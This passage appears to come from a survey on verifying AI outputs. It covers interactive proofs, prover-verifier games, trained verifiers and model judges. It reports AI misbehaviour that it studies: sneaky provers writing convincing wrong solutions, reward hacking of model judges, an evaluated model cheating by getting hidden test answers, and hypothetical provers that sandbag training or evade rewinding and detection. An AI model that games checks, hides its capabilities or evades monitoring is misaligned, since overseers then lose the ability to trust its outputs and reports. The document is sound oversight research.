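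Guan and colleagues also assume robustness, but they use rewinding to hold the prover to fixed answers. The prover writes down a claimed answer to every oracle question. With these answers filled in, the task becomes an ordinary computation, and the prover can use established methods to prove that it gives the claimed output. The verifier then checks a random sample of the answers against the oracle. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the claimed answers must be wrong. With ε = 5%, the probability that a sample of 36 includes no wrong answers is at most 1/6. The other parts of the proof fail with a combined probability of at most 1/6, so the soundness error is at most 1/3 per run. The verifier can reduce this by repeating the protocol.

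The prover keeps the encoded answers in its own memory, and before each request the verifier restores the model to its state when it finished writing them. This fixes the model's reply to every possible request before the first one arrives, which is as good for the verifier as a written list.

The protocol is statistically sound. After reading the description of the computation once, its verifier does much less work than the verifiers in Chen and colleagues' statistically sound protocols. The time this work takes depends on the lengths of the input and output and on ε, but hardly at all on the size of the computation.

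The verifier still has to rewind all the storage the model can use. This is manageable for a model that only reads and writes text on a machine the verifier controls. An AI agent with access to files or the internet is harder to contain. It could save a note that the verifier asked for entry 17, then read the note after the verifier rewinds the agent. Rewinding therefore replaces an assumption about what the model can compute with one about where it can write. The assumption about where it can write is easier to test, but a single overlooked cache or shared folder could make it false.

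Guan and colleagues tested the resources their protocol requires on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guessed the digit from only six pixels of an image, and it was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. Each computation queried the oracle on many random views of one image and output whether the oracle judged more than half of them to look like a given digit. They varied the number of views from 256 to 2²⁶, about 67 million.

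At a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, the verifier needed a median of about 76 questions at every size, because the computations stayed about 30%-robust regardless of the number of views. Direct evaluation needed 840,000 times as many questions at the largest size. The verifier's computing time was about 7,000 times that of direct evaluation with 256 views, fell below it at about seven million views, and was about an eighth of it at 2²⁶ views. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation at the largest sizes.

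The time comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage because each of the oracle's answers was looked up in a table in a fraction of a nanosecond. If a person had to give each answer, asking 76 questions instead of 256 would save time even at the smallest size.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether the protocol is needed. Guan and colleagues admit that a verifier could estimate this kind of majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The prover becomes necessary when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and these computations did neither. Guan and colleagues also selected 50 images on which the classifier's votes were lopsided enough to qualify, so the results do not show that a typical image would.

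### Which real tasks are robust

Robustness is plausible for questions about averages and shares, such as whether a company handled most complaints fairly, whether one translation system is clearly better than another, or whether at least 90% of the labels in a dataset are right.

It is much less plausible for the tasks that motivate this research. One clause that makes the client liable for unlimited damages can ruin an otherwise perfect contract. A company that made one illegal payment among 50,000 legal ones has still broken the law. If one error among 100,000 lines of code lets anyone log in, the verifier needs about 300,000 random checks to find it with probability 95%.

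Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgment. People make mistakes, so an output that changes with a few of their answers would not mean much. This argument is good for a vote but weaker for the contract, because a single clause determines whether the client faces unlimited damages, and that matters a great deal.

Another proposal is to add redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces the effect of reviewers' mistakes, but it can make a lying prover harder to catch. Suppose eleven reviewers judge each of 100 clauses, and all eleven would reject the one bad clause. To hide it, the prover has to misreport six of their verdicts. Those six are 0.55% of the 1,100 verdicts, whereas with one reviewer the prover would have to misreport one verdict in 100, or 1%. To have a 95% chance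 of catching a misreported verdict, the verifier therefore needs 548 random checks instead of 299.

The verifier would do better with a set of questions in which one flaw changes many answers, as a single wrong entry does in Freivalds' check. It could ask the lawyer whether a random half of the clauses contains a flaw, so that one bad clause would affect about half of such questions, but the lawyer would have to read 50 clauses to answer each one. AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this as an open problem. Error correction can make an unstable computation stable, and AISI asks whether similar theorems exist for tasks in natural language.

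According to the same agenda, most practical computations have at least one unstable point, such as the step that defines the problem before anyone gathers evidence. An error there can make the whole computation fail. A careless model that gets a random 1% of its answers wrong has only a 1% chance of getting a particular crucial answer wrong, whereas a deceptive model can put its only error there. AISI suspects that a protocol could work with less stability if it only had to prevent intentional mistakes, but nobody has yet proved a theorem to this effect.

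If the user knows where the unstable points are, a person can check those in full and only a random sample of the rest. For example, a lawyer will read the liability clause of a contract anyway. But an adversarial prover would then put the flaw somewhere else, perhaps in a definition on page 90 that changes what the liability clause means.

Even for a simple vote, the verifier needs to know ε to decide how many checks to make. Guan and colleagues calculated it for their digit experiment from the full set of oracle answers, which a real verifier is meant to avoid collecting. For votes, the verifier can get around this by demanding a clearer result than the user needs. If the user wants to know whether most complaints were handled fairly, the verifier can require proof that at least 60% were. If at most half were fair, a prover claiming 60% must give false answers for at least 10% of the complaints,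 however close the real vote is. If the true share is 55%, an honest prover cannot meet the requirement, so the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

Both sets of protocols also require the verifier to have a complete description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. For a question like "is this contract sound?", someone has to write that description first. Chen and colleagues leave open the problem of how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to break down this way.

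### The oracle is correct by definition

When a task is robust and the procedure is right, the theorems guarantee that an accepted output matches what the oracle's answers imply, but not that those answers are true. If the lawyer would approve a harmful clause, a prover's report of her approval is correct under the protocol, and the verifier accepts.

A robust argument can tolerate some of these errors, but they reduce how many verdicts a deceptive prover has to misreport. Suppose a false conclusion requires at least 5% of the verdicts to be wrong, and the lawyer would get 3% wrong. The prover can exploit all of her mistakes and then needs to misreport only another 2%. Keeping its chance of success below 5% then takes 149 checks instead of 59. If she would get 5% wrong, the prover may not have to misreport anything, and no number of checks will help.

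The theory also treats the oracle as a fixed function, whose answer to a question never depends on earlier questions, but people are less consistent. AISI points out that human judges' biases are also highly correlated, both between judges and over time, so a panel may make the same mistake as a single reviewer. A prover that knows these biases could build its case on questions that people tend to get wrong. AISI lists stopping such questions from reaching the oracle as another unsolved problem.

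## Trained verifiers and provers that learn to fool them

When nobody can write an exact check and human review is too expensive, developers often train a neural network to judge answers. The network reads a problem and a proposed solution and outputs a score, and the verifier accepts the solution if the score is high enough. No one knows how to prove a useful soundness bound for a large network. Developers can only estimate its soundness, usually by running it on wrong answers and counting how many it accepts.

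### Private search defeats a low average error rate

Suppose a network accepts one in every thousand wrong answers in a large test set. A prover that submits one wrong answer at random from the same source succeeds with probability 0.001. But a prover that has a copy of the network, or can predict its scores, can try out many answers before it submits any. If it tries 1,000 wrong candidates, and each independently passes with probability 0.001, the probability that it finds at least one that passes is

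1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With 3,000 candidates the probability is 0.95. The verifier sees only the candidate that passes.

Lowering a trained verifier's average error rate doesn't help much, because a prover can search for errors faster than people can test for them. To limit a prover with a million private attempts to a 1% chance of fooling the verifier, the verifier would have to accept only one wrong answer in 100 million. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a developer would have to test the verifier on about 300 million wrong answers and find that it accepted none.

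Ten rounds of Freivalds' check have nearly the same error rate, 1 in 1,024, but the prover gains nothing by searching privately for a wrong answer that passes, because the verifier draws its random vectors only after the prover has sent its matrix. A trained network usually draws no such random challenge, so its verdict on a given text is fixed before the prover starts searching. Making the verdict random fixes this only if every wrong answer, even the most persuasive, has a low chance of passing.

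Reinforcement learning searches more effectively than trying candidates at random. It adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earned a reward, so each score makes the next batch of candidates more likely to pass the verifier.

### Why the verifier should choose its method first

One way to make a verifier network harder to fool is to train it against a prover that learns to fool it. In the prover-verifier games of Anil and colleagues, the verifier answers yes-or-no questions. It is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

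Ideally, training ends in an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy. Whether that equilibrium is a sound and complete protocol depends on which player chooses its strategy first and when the players see the question. The eight possible orders fall into four groups.

| Order of moves | Is every equilibrium a valid protocol? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier settles its strategy before it sees the question, and the prover responds to that strategy (2 orders) | Yes | Nothing, if training reaches the equilibrium |
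| Both settle at once, then see the question (1 order) | No | The verifier ignores the prover, so the prover has no reason to send useful proofs |
| The prover settles first, then the verifier, then both see the question (1 order) | No | The prover does best by sending messages that carry no information |
| The verifier sees the question before it settles (4 orders) | No | The verifier outputs the answer to that one question and never learns to check anything |

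The order in the first row works because the prover already knows the verifier's method and can pick its best attack on it. The verifier can only do well with a method that survives that attack, which is also what soundness requires. The verifier can publish its method and still keep its coin flips secret, so this order is compatible with the rule that a prover must commit before it sees the challenge.

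Anil and colleagues tested this on toy problems. In one, a ten-by-ten image contains a plus sign in one of two colours, and the verifier must identify the colour but can process only part of the image. The prover sends it a location to examine. Training used the simultaneous version of the game, which takes less computation, so the researchers had to check separately that the result was robust. They froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover further and by adjusting the prover's messages directly with a powerful optimiser. On a scale from 0 to 1, the verifier scored 1.0 against the first attack and 0.99 against the second. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0 against both.

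Accuracy during training would not have shown this difference. A verifier can be accurate because it has learned to spot some habit of its training partner that happens to accompany false claims, and a new prover may not have that habit. The attacks on the frozen verifier remove this advantage, but as Anil and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot rule out hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

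### When the best average is a bad protocol

The proof behind the first row of the table assumes that a perfect protocol exists, in which the verifier never accepts a false claim. In many of the most powerful interactive proofs, the verifier can accept one. In the squares game, for example, a lying prover has a small chance of guessing every coin flip. Hammond and Adam-Day show that when verifiers may randomise and make occasional errors, a protocol can be an equilibrium without being valid, or valid without being an equilibrium.

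The counterexample has only four possible inputs. If one true claim is common enough, the verifier gets its best average result by accepting most of what it receives, including false claims. A valid protocol exists, but the verifier would have to do worse on the common claim to follow it.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore define the players' losses by the worst input instead of the average over inputs, and they let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. With these changes, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier moves first. Training to that standard is hard because the worst input may not be in the training data. One suggestion is to add a third player that searches for the inputs on which the other two do worst, but soundness then depends on how well that player searches.

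They also tried several protocols on computer code. Language models acting as provers discussed a program with a smaller verifier model, which had to decide whether the program met its specification. Each programming problem came with one working solution and one with a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Letting the verifier question one or two provers improved its accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

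The researchers then ran each test case ten times and counted the cases where the verifier was wrong every time. These cases are the most dangerous because repeating the check doesn't help. Most of the protocols had noticeably fewer of them than the verifier trained alone. But the experiments did not use the more advanced methods for worst-case training, and Hammond and Adam-Day write that nobody should take the work as guaranteeing safety.

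### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to written solutions of grade-school maths problems. The prover and verifier were both language models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiments, the prover had about 1,000 times the verifier's pretraining compute, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

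A single prover model plays one of two roles, depending on its instructions. In both roles it earns reward for convincing the verifier, but the helpful prover must do so with correct solutions and the sneaky prover with incorrect ones. A program checks each final answer against the known correct answer, so whether a solution counts as correct doesn't depend on the verifier. Training proceeds in rounds.

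1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover against it, in both roles, with reinforcement learning.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's examples, reset both models to their starting state and begin the next round.

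A trick that worked in one round therefore becomes training material for the next verifier, and the sneaky prover has to find another.

OpenAI's summary includes a problem that shows how the sneaky prover's tricks changed. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1 the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna was 9 and then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3 it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Every multiplication in round 3 is correct, so only a reader who goes back to the problem will notice the wrong multiplier for Shawna.

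The exact form of the reward mattered. A simple version gives the prover the verifier's score when the solution fits the prover's role and a fixed penalty when it doesn't. With this reward, the sneaky prover did not consistently need more training to succeed in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different writing styles, so the verifier could sort solutions by style without learning to check the maths. A very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training.

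The version that worked better puts persuasiveness first. It compares each solution's score with the average for several solutions to the same problem in the same role. Any solution that isn't above average gets −1, so the sneaky prover gains nothing from an unconvincing wrong answer. A solution that scores 2 points above average gets 2 if it fits the role and −2 if it doesn't. With this reward, the small classifier could separate the two styles in the first round but did little better than guessing in the last.

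### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness more narrowly than the classical theory does. Their verifier has to reject every wrong solution, but only from provers in the same model family as the helpful one. They prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first.

The main step of the proof is that if the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. This step requires that the sneaky prover be able to switch to any solution, so the theorem assumes an unrestricted class of provers, containing every possible way of assigning solutions to problems. A real language model can represent only some of these assignments, and training explores only part of what the model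 could do. If the sneaky prover never finds the wrong solution that the verifier would accept, training can converge without fixing the flaw.

The theorem also doesn't show that a weak verifier can be sound. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a similar theorem with classical soundness, which is stronger because it covers all wrong solutions, whichever model wrote them. The proof relies on the existence of a verifier that classifies every solution correctly. Such a verifier exists as a mathematical function, but a small network may be unable to compute it, and one that could might not need the prover's help.

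Kim and Lee trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. In its sneaky role, the model needed more training steps to find convincing wrong answers in the second round than in the first. This suggests that the verifier improved, but the results cover only two rounds and don't show how many wrong solutions it would still accept.

### How the verifiers held up

To test their verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that played only the sneaky role and shared no weights with the helpful prover. They used three rewards for these attacks and recorded how many training steps each attack needed. The results depended strongly on the verifier's size, measured by its compute relative to the prover's.

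| Relative size of verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Training was unstable and produced weak provers with barely readable solutions |
| 10⁻³ | Two of the three attacks kept finding exploits until round 4 |
| 10⁻² | No attack found an exploit after round 0 within 8,000 training steps |
| 1 (equal size) | The verifier did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read |

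The result for relative size 10⁻² is encouraging because a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute became able to withstand attacks that had worked in round 0, before its training included any sneaky solutions. It is still far from a soundness bound, partly because of what counted as an exploit. Two of the attacks counted as successful only if the sneaky prover got at least 95% of its answers wrong and its wrong solutions scored as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third attack rewarded only a high score and counted as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. A prover that could fool the verifier on only one problem in fifty would not have met any of these criteria, even though the verifier would accept a false answer on that problem.

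The attacks were also limited to 8,000 training steps, so the results show that an exploit was too hard to find with that much training, not that none existed. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and say they know of no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the model family. They take the results as evidence that an attacker would need more compute. That is useful to know if the attacker is a person with limited money, but less so if it is a model whose abilities nobody has measured.

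They also ran a test that resembles the private search described above. For each problem, they sampled up to 2,560 solutions, assembled sets in which half were wrong, and checked whether the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. Verifiers from later rounds picked a correct solution more often, even from large sets. However, the helpful prover wrote the candidates, so the wrong ones were mistakes, not solutions written to fool the verifier.

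It is less clear why training failed at the two extremes. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the most important setting only for verifiers of relative size 10⁻³, so better tuning might have helped. They also suspect that a very small verifier may be unable to follow the solutions, and that a prover the same size as the verifier can more easily simulate its mistakes. If they are right about the prover, that is a bad sign for oversight of superhuman models, because a much stronger model might also learn to predict its verifier's mistakes, through greater ability instead of similarity. It could then search for answers the verifier would accept without running the verifier.

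### What people could check in 45 seconds

The small verifier was partly a stand-in for people, so Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge the solutions. In the main study, 75 paid contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions, never told the contractors whether their judgments were right, and capped the work at four hours per person. They dropped four contractors who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgments.

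Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the trained prover solved many more problems. This is surprising because the prover had learned to write solutions that a small language model would accept, and nobody had trained it to be clear to people.

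For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer, with no verifier and no sneaky role. Its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reported that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors when evaluating these highly optimised solutions. So a model's mistakes can become harder for people to catch even when nothing in its training rewards deception.

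The evidence about people facing a prover that does try to deceive them is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had one minute per solution. They caught a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's errors at first, but their accuracy fell in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become tired or bored. Practice would have raised their accuracy, so the true decline could also be larger than the observed one. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot was flawed, but their abstract reports the decline without that caveat.

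As another measure of how subtle the errors became, GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose from round to round, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. By the later rounds the errors were limited to a few places, but GPT-4 could still find them. If the prover is superhuman, there may be no stronger model that anyone trusts to find its errors.

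### Provers stronger than any used in training

Verifiers are trained to check answers from future models, which may be stronger than any prover the verifier has faced. Freivalds' bound still holds against a stronger prover, but the evidence that a trained verifier is reliable comes from the attacks it has withstood, and a stronger prover may find new ones.

Kirchner and colleagues use a narrower definition of soundness that restricts the sneaky prover to the helpful prover's model family, because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training. This restriction is reasonable if developers retrain the verifier for every new model and the sneaky prover used in training is as good at deception as the deployed model will be. Zhang and colleagues describe prover-verifier games as mainly a training method that makes a model's outputs easier to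 check, in contrast to protocols that check each answer when someone wants to use it.

Retraining faces two problems. The first is that researchers must know the correct answers, both to label the verifier's examples and to reward the sneaky prover for being wrong. They know the answers to grade-school maths problems, but for a task that no person or trusted program can solve, they would have to train on easier problems and hope that the verifier's skill carries over. Kirchner and colleagues used only one dataset, so they did not test whether it does. A verifier might learn to catch misread multipliers in word problems but still miss subtle errors in a new proof or a large program.

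The other problem is that the prover may withhold its best tricks during training. If a model already intends to deceive its overseers later, it can deliberately play the sneaky prover badly and keep its most effective wrong solutions out of the verifier's training data. The verifier would then look robust in every test that used this model as the attacker. A proof of soundness doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on anyone's effort to break the verifier.

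The training also produces a model that is good at writing convincing falsehoods. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using it to generate subtle errors for training models that write critiques. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that training powerful systems to be persuasive could also lead to the manipulation of people.

### Model judges used as rewards

Using a model judge's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning is close to attacking the judge. If the judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer and those are easier to produce than right ones, training will tend to favour them, even if the trained model has no intent to fool the judge.

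Studies have found that provers readily learn to fool verifiers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) concludes that language models used as maths judges without special training are easy to exploit. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to write increasingly complicated output until the benchmark's model judge was overwhelmed and accepted wrong results. The researchers added a general check on style, which stopped this exploit and prevented further ones in their follow-up experiments. Like a new round of a prover-verifier game, this shows that the verifier now resists the attacks that this agent found, but a different agent may find others.

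*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes an experiment in which a single flaw, a false acceptance triggered by a particular word, cut the trained model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, because the extra reward was too small. In one set of experiments, training collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed, so a single clean training run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to use. Even with a deterministic logic checker, which has no learned judgment to fool, the measured reward and the true reward still diverged from about step 250.

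Showing a judge many kinds of bad answer before training may expose its flaws, but *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that this doesn't reveal which flaws the model will exploit. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. The paper's audit of the judge and the model together, before training, predicted which loophole the model would exploit first.

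The same work explains why hard problems make matters worse. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the judge gives 1 to those it accepts and 0 to the others. If it accepts seven, including one that exploits a flaw, the exploit gets a weight of 0.38. If the question is so hard that the exploit is the only accepted answer, its weight is 2.65, seven times as much. The push towards cheating is therefore strongest on problems the model can't solve honestly, which are often problems people can't solve either.

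*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that if a judge wrongly accepts a certain form of answer, the trained model also uses that form on new questions, whereas an exploit based on one wrongly accepted answer to one question stays confined to the training set.

These experiments show how ordinary training exploits a faulty judge, but a deliberately deceptive prover could do more. It doesn't have to find flaws by chance, so an audit of its usual outputs may not predict where it will attack. It can also use flaws that are too unreliable for ordinary training to pick up, and even a trick that works half the time gives the verifier a soundness error of at least 0.5.

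### How an unsound scorer distorts a measurement

A benchmark's scoring program is also a verifier, because it accepts or rejects each attempt. The developer or regulator then relies on the total. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a suite of software tasks. METR summarises performance as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time.

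The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In some attempts, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same setup, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

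| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

A scorer that looked only at whether an attempt passed would have reported the last figure, which is at least 24 times the first. The first figure, 11.3 hours, is too high if METR missed some of the cheating, and too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

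METR still judged that the model was not far more capable than other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. With a scorer that could not be fooled, METR would have had less need for OpenAI's figures.

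Better detection helps only as long as it keeps up with the model. If developers penalise the cheating they detect, the model may learn to stop cheating or to cheat in ways they don't detect. Either would look like an improvement in the next evaluation. METR writes that it could become more worried about future models if they misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks testing a model before release cannot show whether this has happened, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

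## Whether honest answers get through

A verifier that rejected everything would avoid every exploit in the last section, but it would fail completeness because it would also reject correct answers from an honest model. Completeness is demanding for an honest model, which must find both the right answer and a form of support that this particular verifier can check. The classical definition requires only that some honest prover can do this, but a user has one model and needs that model to do it.

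A true answer can fail to get through because no short support for it exists, because the model can't produce the support, or because the verifier makes a mistake in checking it.

Merlin's diagram of every possible pairing correctly supported his answer, but nobody could read it. Whether shorter support exists depends partly on what kind of conversation the verifier allows. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair. But the verifier can secretly pick one of the networks, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a capable prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue and the prover has to guess, as in the squares game. For other claims, no conversation helps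 much. For example, someone has to read nearly all of the contract's 1,000 clauses to be confident that it is sound.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the network game, among other tasks, to test whether language models can produce the support a verifier needs. Each of its 100 cases gives the model a true claim to prove to a program, in a fixed protocol. The programs reject a correct proof less than once in ten billion times, so almost all the failures are the model's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved 62 of the 100 claims on average over three runs, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra proved 41. In a closer look at the 40 cases that need several rounds of conversation, Sol failed 16. In 8 of those 16, it had found the right method but failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in following the protocol or using its tools.

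These rates don't predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because Shu and colleagues kept only cases that at least one weaker model had failed. They also kept only cases that Sol could prove when given the problem's hidden structure and a reference solution. So every case had short support, and Sol could produce it with that help.

The remaining cause of honest answers being rejected is mistakes by the verifier. An organiser checking a conference schedule may misread a correct time comparison, and a test suite may fail a correct program. From outside, all these rejections look alike. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rejection in their protocol means only that the verifier did not accept the claim, not that the claim is false.

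### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes by both the model and the person, and ask how many checks a review should have. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A botched check might pass anything, so a false claim passes a check with probability at most

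q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The verifier starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. It rejects the answer as soon as a check fails. It accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chance of false acceptance the user will tolerate, and rejects if the time for checks runs out first.

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.55, and each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.82. For δ = 0.01, the verifier accepts once the evidence reaches 100. This happens on the eighth pass, when the evidence rises from about 66 to about 119.

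The probability that a false claim is ever accepted is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. This is because, when the claim is false, the evidence grows by a factor of 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero, so it never grows on average. Likewise, a gambler who starts with £1 and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, however he varies his bets.

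The bound covers the whole review, so the reviewer can choose each question based on earlier answers. But the model might use its answers to steer the reviewer away from an error. The reviewer therefore has to mix in random draws from a list fixed in advance, and the evidence for each pass counts only the chance that a random draw would have caught something.

For a true claim, let a be the lowest chance that an honest model answers a question adequately. The claim then gets through n rounds with probability at least (a × c)^n. With the same reviewer and eight rounds, lowering a from 1 to 0.99 reduces this minimum from 43% to 40%.

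A review is (δ, γ)-certified if these bounds guarantee that it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and rejects a true claim from an honest model with probability at most γ. The soundness target, δ, sets the minimum length of a qualifying review, and the completeness target, γ, sets the maximum. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, with δ = 0.10 and γ = 0.20, any length from 2 to 11 checks qualifies, but in other examples no length meets both targets.

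All of this depends on c, which is hard to establish because it has to hold for every answer the model might give, including accurate answers laid out so that people misread them. An average success rate across many reviewers doesn't show that, and nobody has yet tested the protocol with people.

### What 59 checks do to an honest claim

If a false conclusion requires at least 5% of the verdicts behind it to be wrong, 59 random checks keep the soundness error below 5%. Suppose an honest claim passes each of those checks with probability 0.98, which sounds respectable. If one failure means rejection, its chance of acceptance is

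0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.30.

To reach 90%, the claim would have to pass each check with probability 0.998.

The remedy depends on why honest claims fail. If the failures are slips, such as a misread line, the reviewer can repeat any failed check and count the failure only if the check fails again. An honest claim then passes each check with probability 0.9996. Repeating a check also gives a wrong verdict another chance to go unnoticed, so the reviewer needs slightly more checks. If the reviewer spots a wrong verdict 90% of the time, keeping the soundness error below 5% takes 66 checks without repeats and 73 with them. An honest claim passes all 73 checks 97% of the time, compared with 26% for the 66 checks without repeats.

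A second look doesn't help if the model can't support 2% of its correct verdicts however often the reviewer asks. The verifier then has to tolerate some failures and make enough extra checks to compensate. Assuming now that a check always exposes a wrong verdict, a verifier that makes 311 checks and allows nine failures has a soundness error just under 5% and accepts the honest claim 90% of the time. Making that many checks takes more than five times the original work.

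### Several small checks or one large one

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person checking the product of two 20 by 20 matrices does better with five rounds of Freivalds' check, each a small check, than by multiplying the matrices directly. The targets are to accept a false product at most 5% of the time (δ = 0.05) and reject a true one at most 10% of the time (γ = 0.10). Direct multiplication catches every false product if the person makes no mistake. On the paper's assumptions, the person does the whole calculation correctly 93.8% of the time, so a false product could pass up to 6.2% of the time. With Freivalds' check, a false product has to pass all five rounds, which happens at most 3.3% of the time, and a true product passes at least 91.1% of the time. Four rounds would be too few to meet the 5% target, and six would reject too many true products.

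When the work is split, every extra check is another chance to reject a true claim, and the reviewer has less effort to spend on each. In this example the reviewer has to carry out each small check correctly about 99% of the time, whereas 95% would be enough for a single large check. Small checks therefore help only if they are much easier. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed difficulty of the direct multiplication, it met both targets too. A more expert reviewer might also manage the large check.

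Each round of Freivalds' check has an even chance of exposing any error, which also helps a great deal. By contrast, a ten-session conference schedule has 100 requirements, and if it breaks only one, a random check finds the conflict 1% of the time. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the evidence reaches the threshold for δ = 0.05 only after 332 passed checks, and the guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes that many is less than one in a trillion. Checking all 100 requirements once would be better, but the reviewer would still need to be right 99.8% of the time to give a correct schedule an 80% chance of passing.

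The evidence from people is also discouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### The legibility tax

A model can find the right answer and still explain it in a way that a weaker reader can't use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small language models the start of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. They compared 12 open models using about 84,000 pieces of reasoning in maths, science and law-school logic. The more accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less.

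The correlation was weak (−0.39) and had large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The reasoning was also scratch work rather than a proof written for a verifier. The study therefore shows how legible the models' reasoning is by default, and they may be able to write much more legibly if trained to explain themselves.

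Such training has reduced accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues' prover, which learned to convince a small verifier, solved about 60% of its grade-school maths problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They call this loss the legibility tax, since it is the accuracy given up to make answers easier to check.

Kim and Lee suspected that the trouble came from training one model both to solve problems and to make its solutions checkable, so in February 2026 they split the work between two models. They train the solver only to get the right answer. They then freeze it and train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. As in Kirchner and colleagues' game, a sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers, and the verifier learns to tell the two versions apart.

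The faithful translator gets a fixed penalty if its final answer differs from the solver's or if its text convinces the verifier less than its average attempt does. Otherwise, a more convincing text earns a higher reward if the solver was right and a lower one if the solver was wrong, so the translator has no reason to make the solver's mistakes look good.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
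|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
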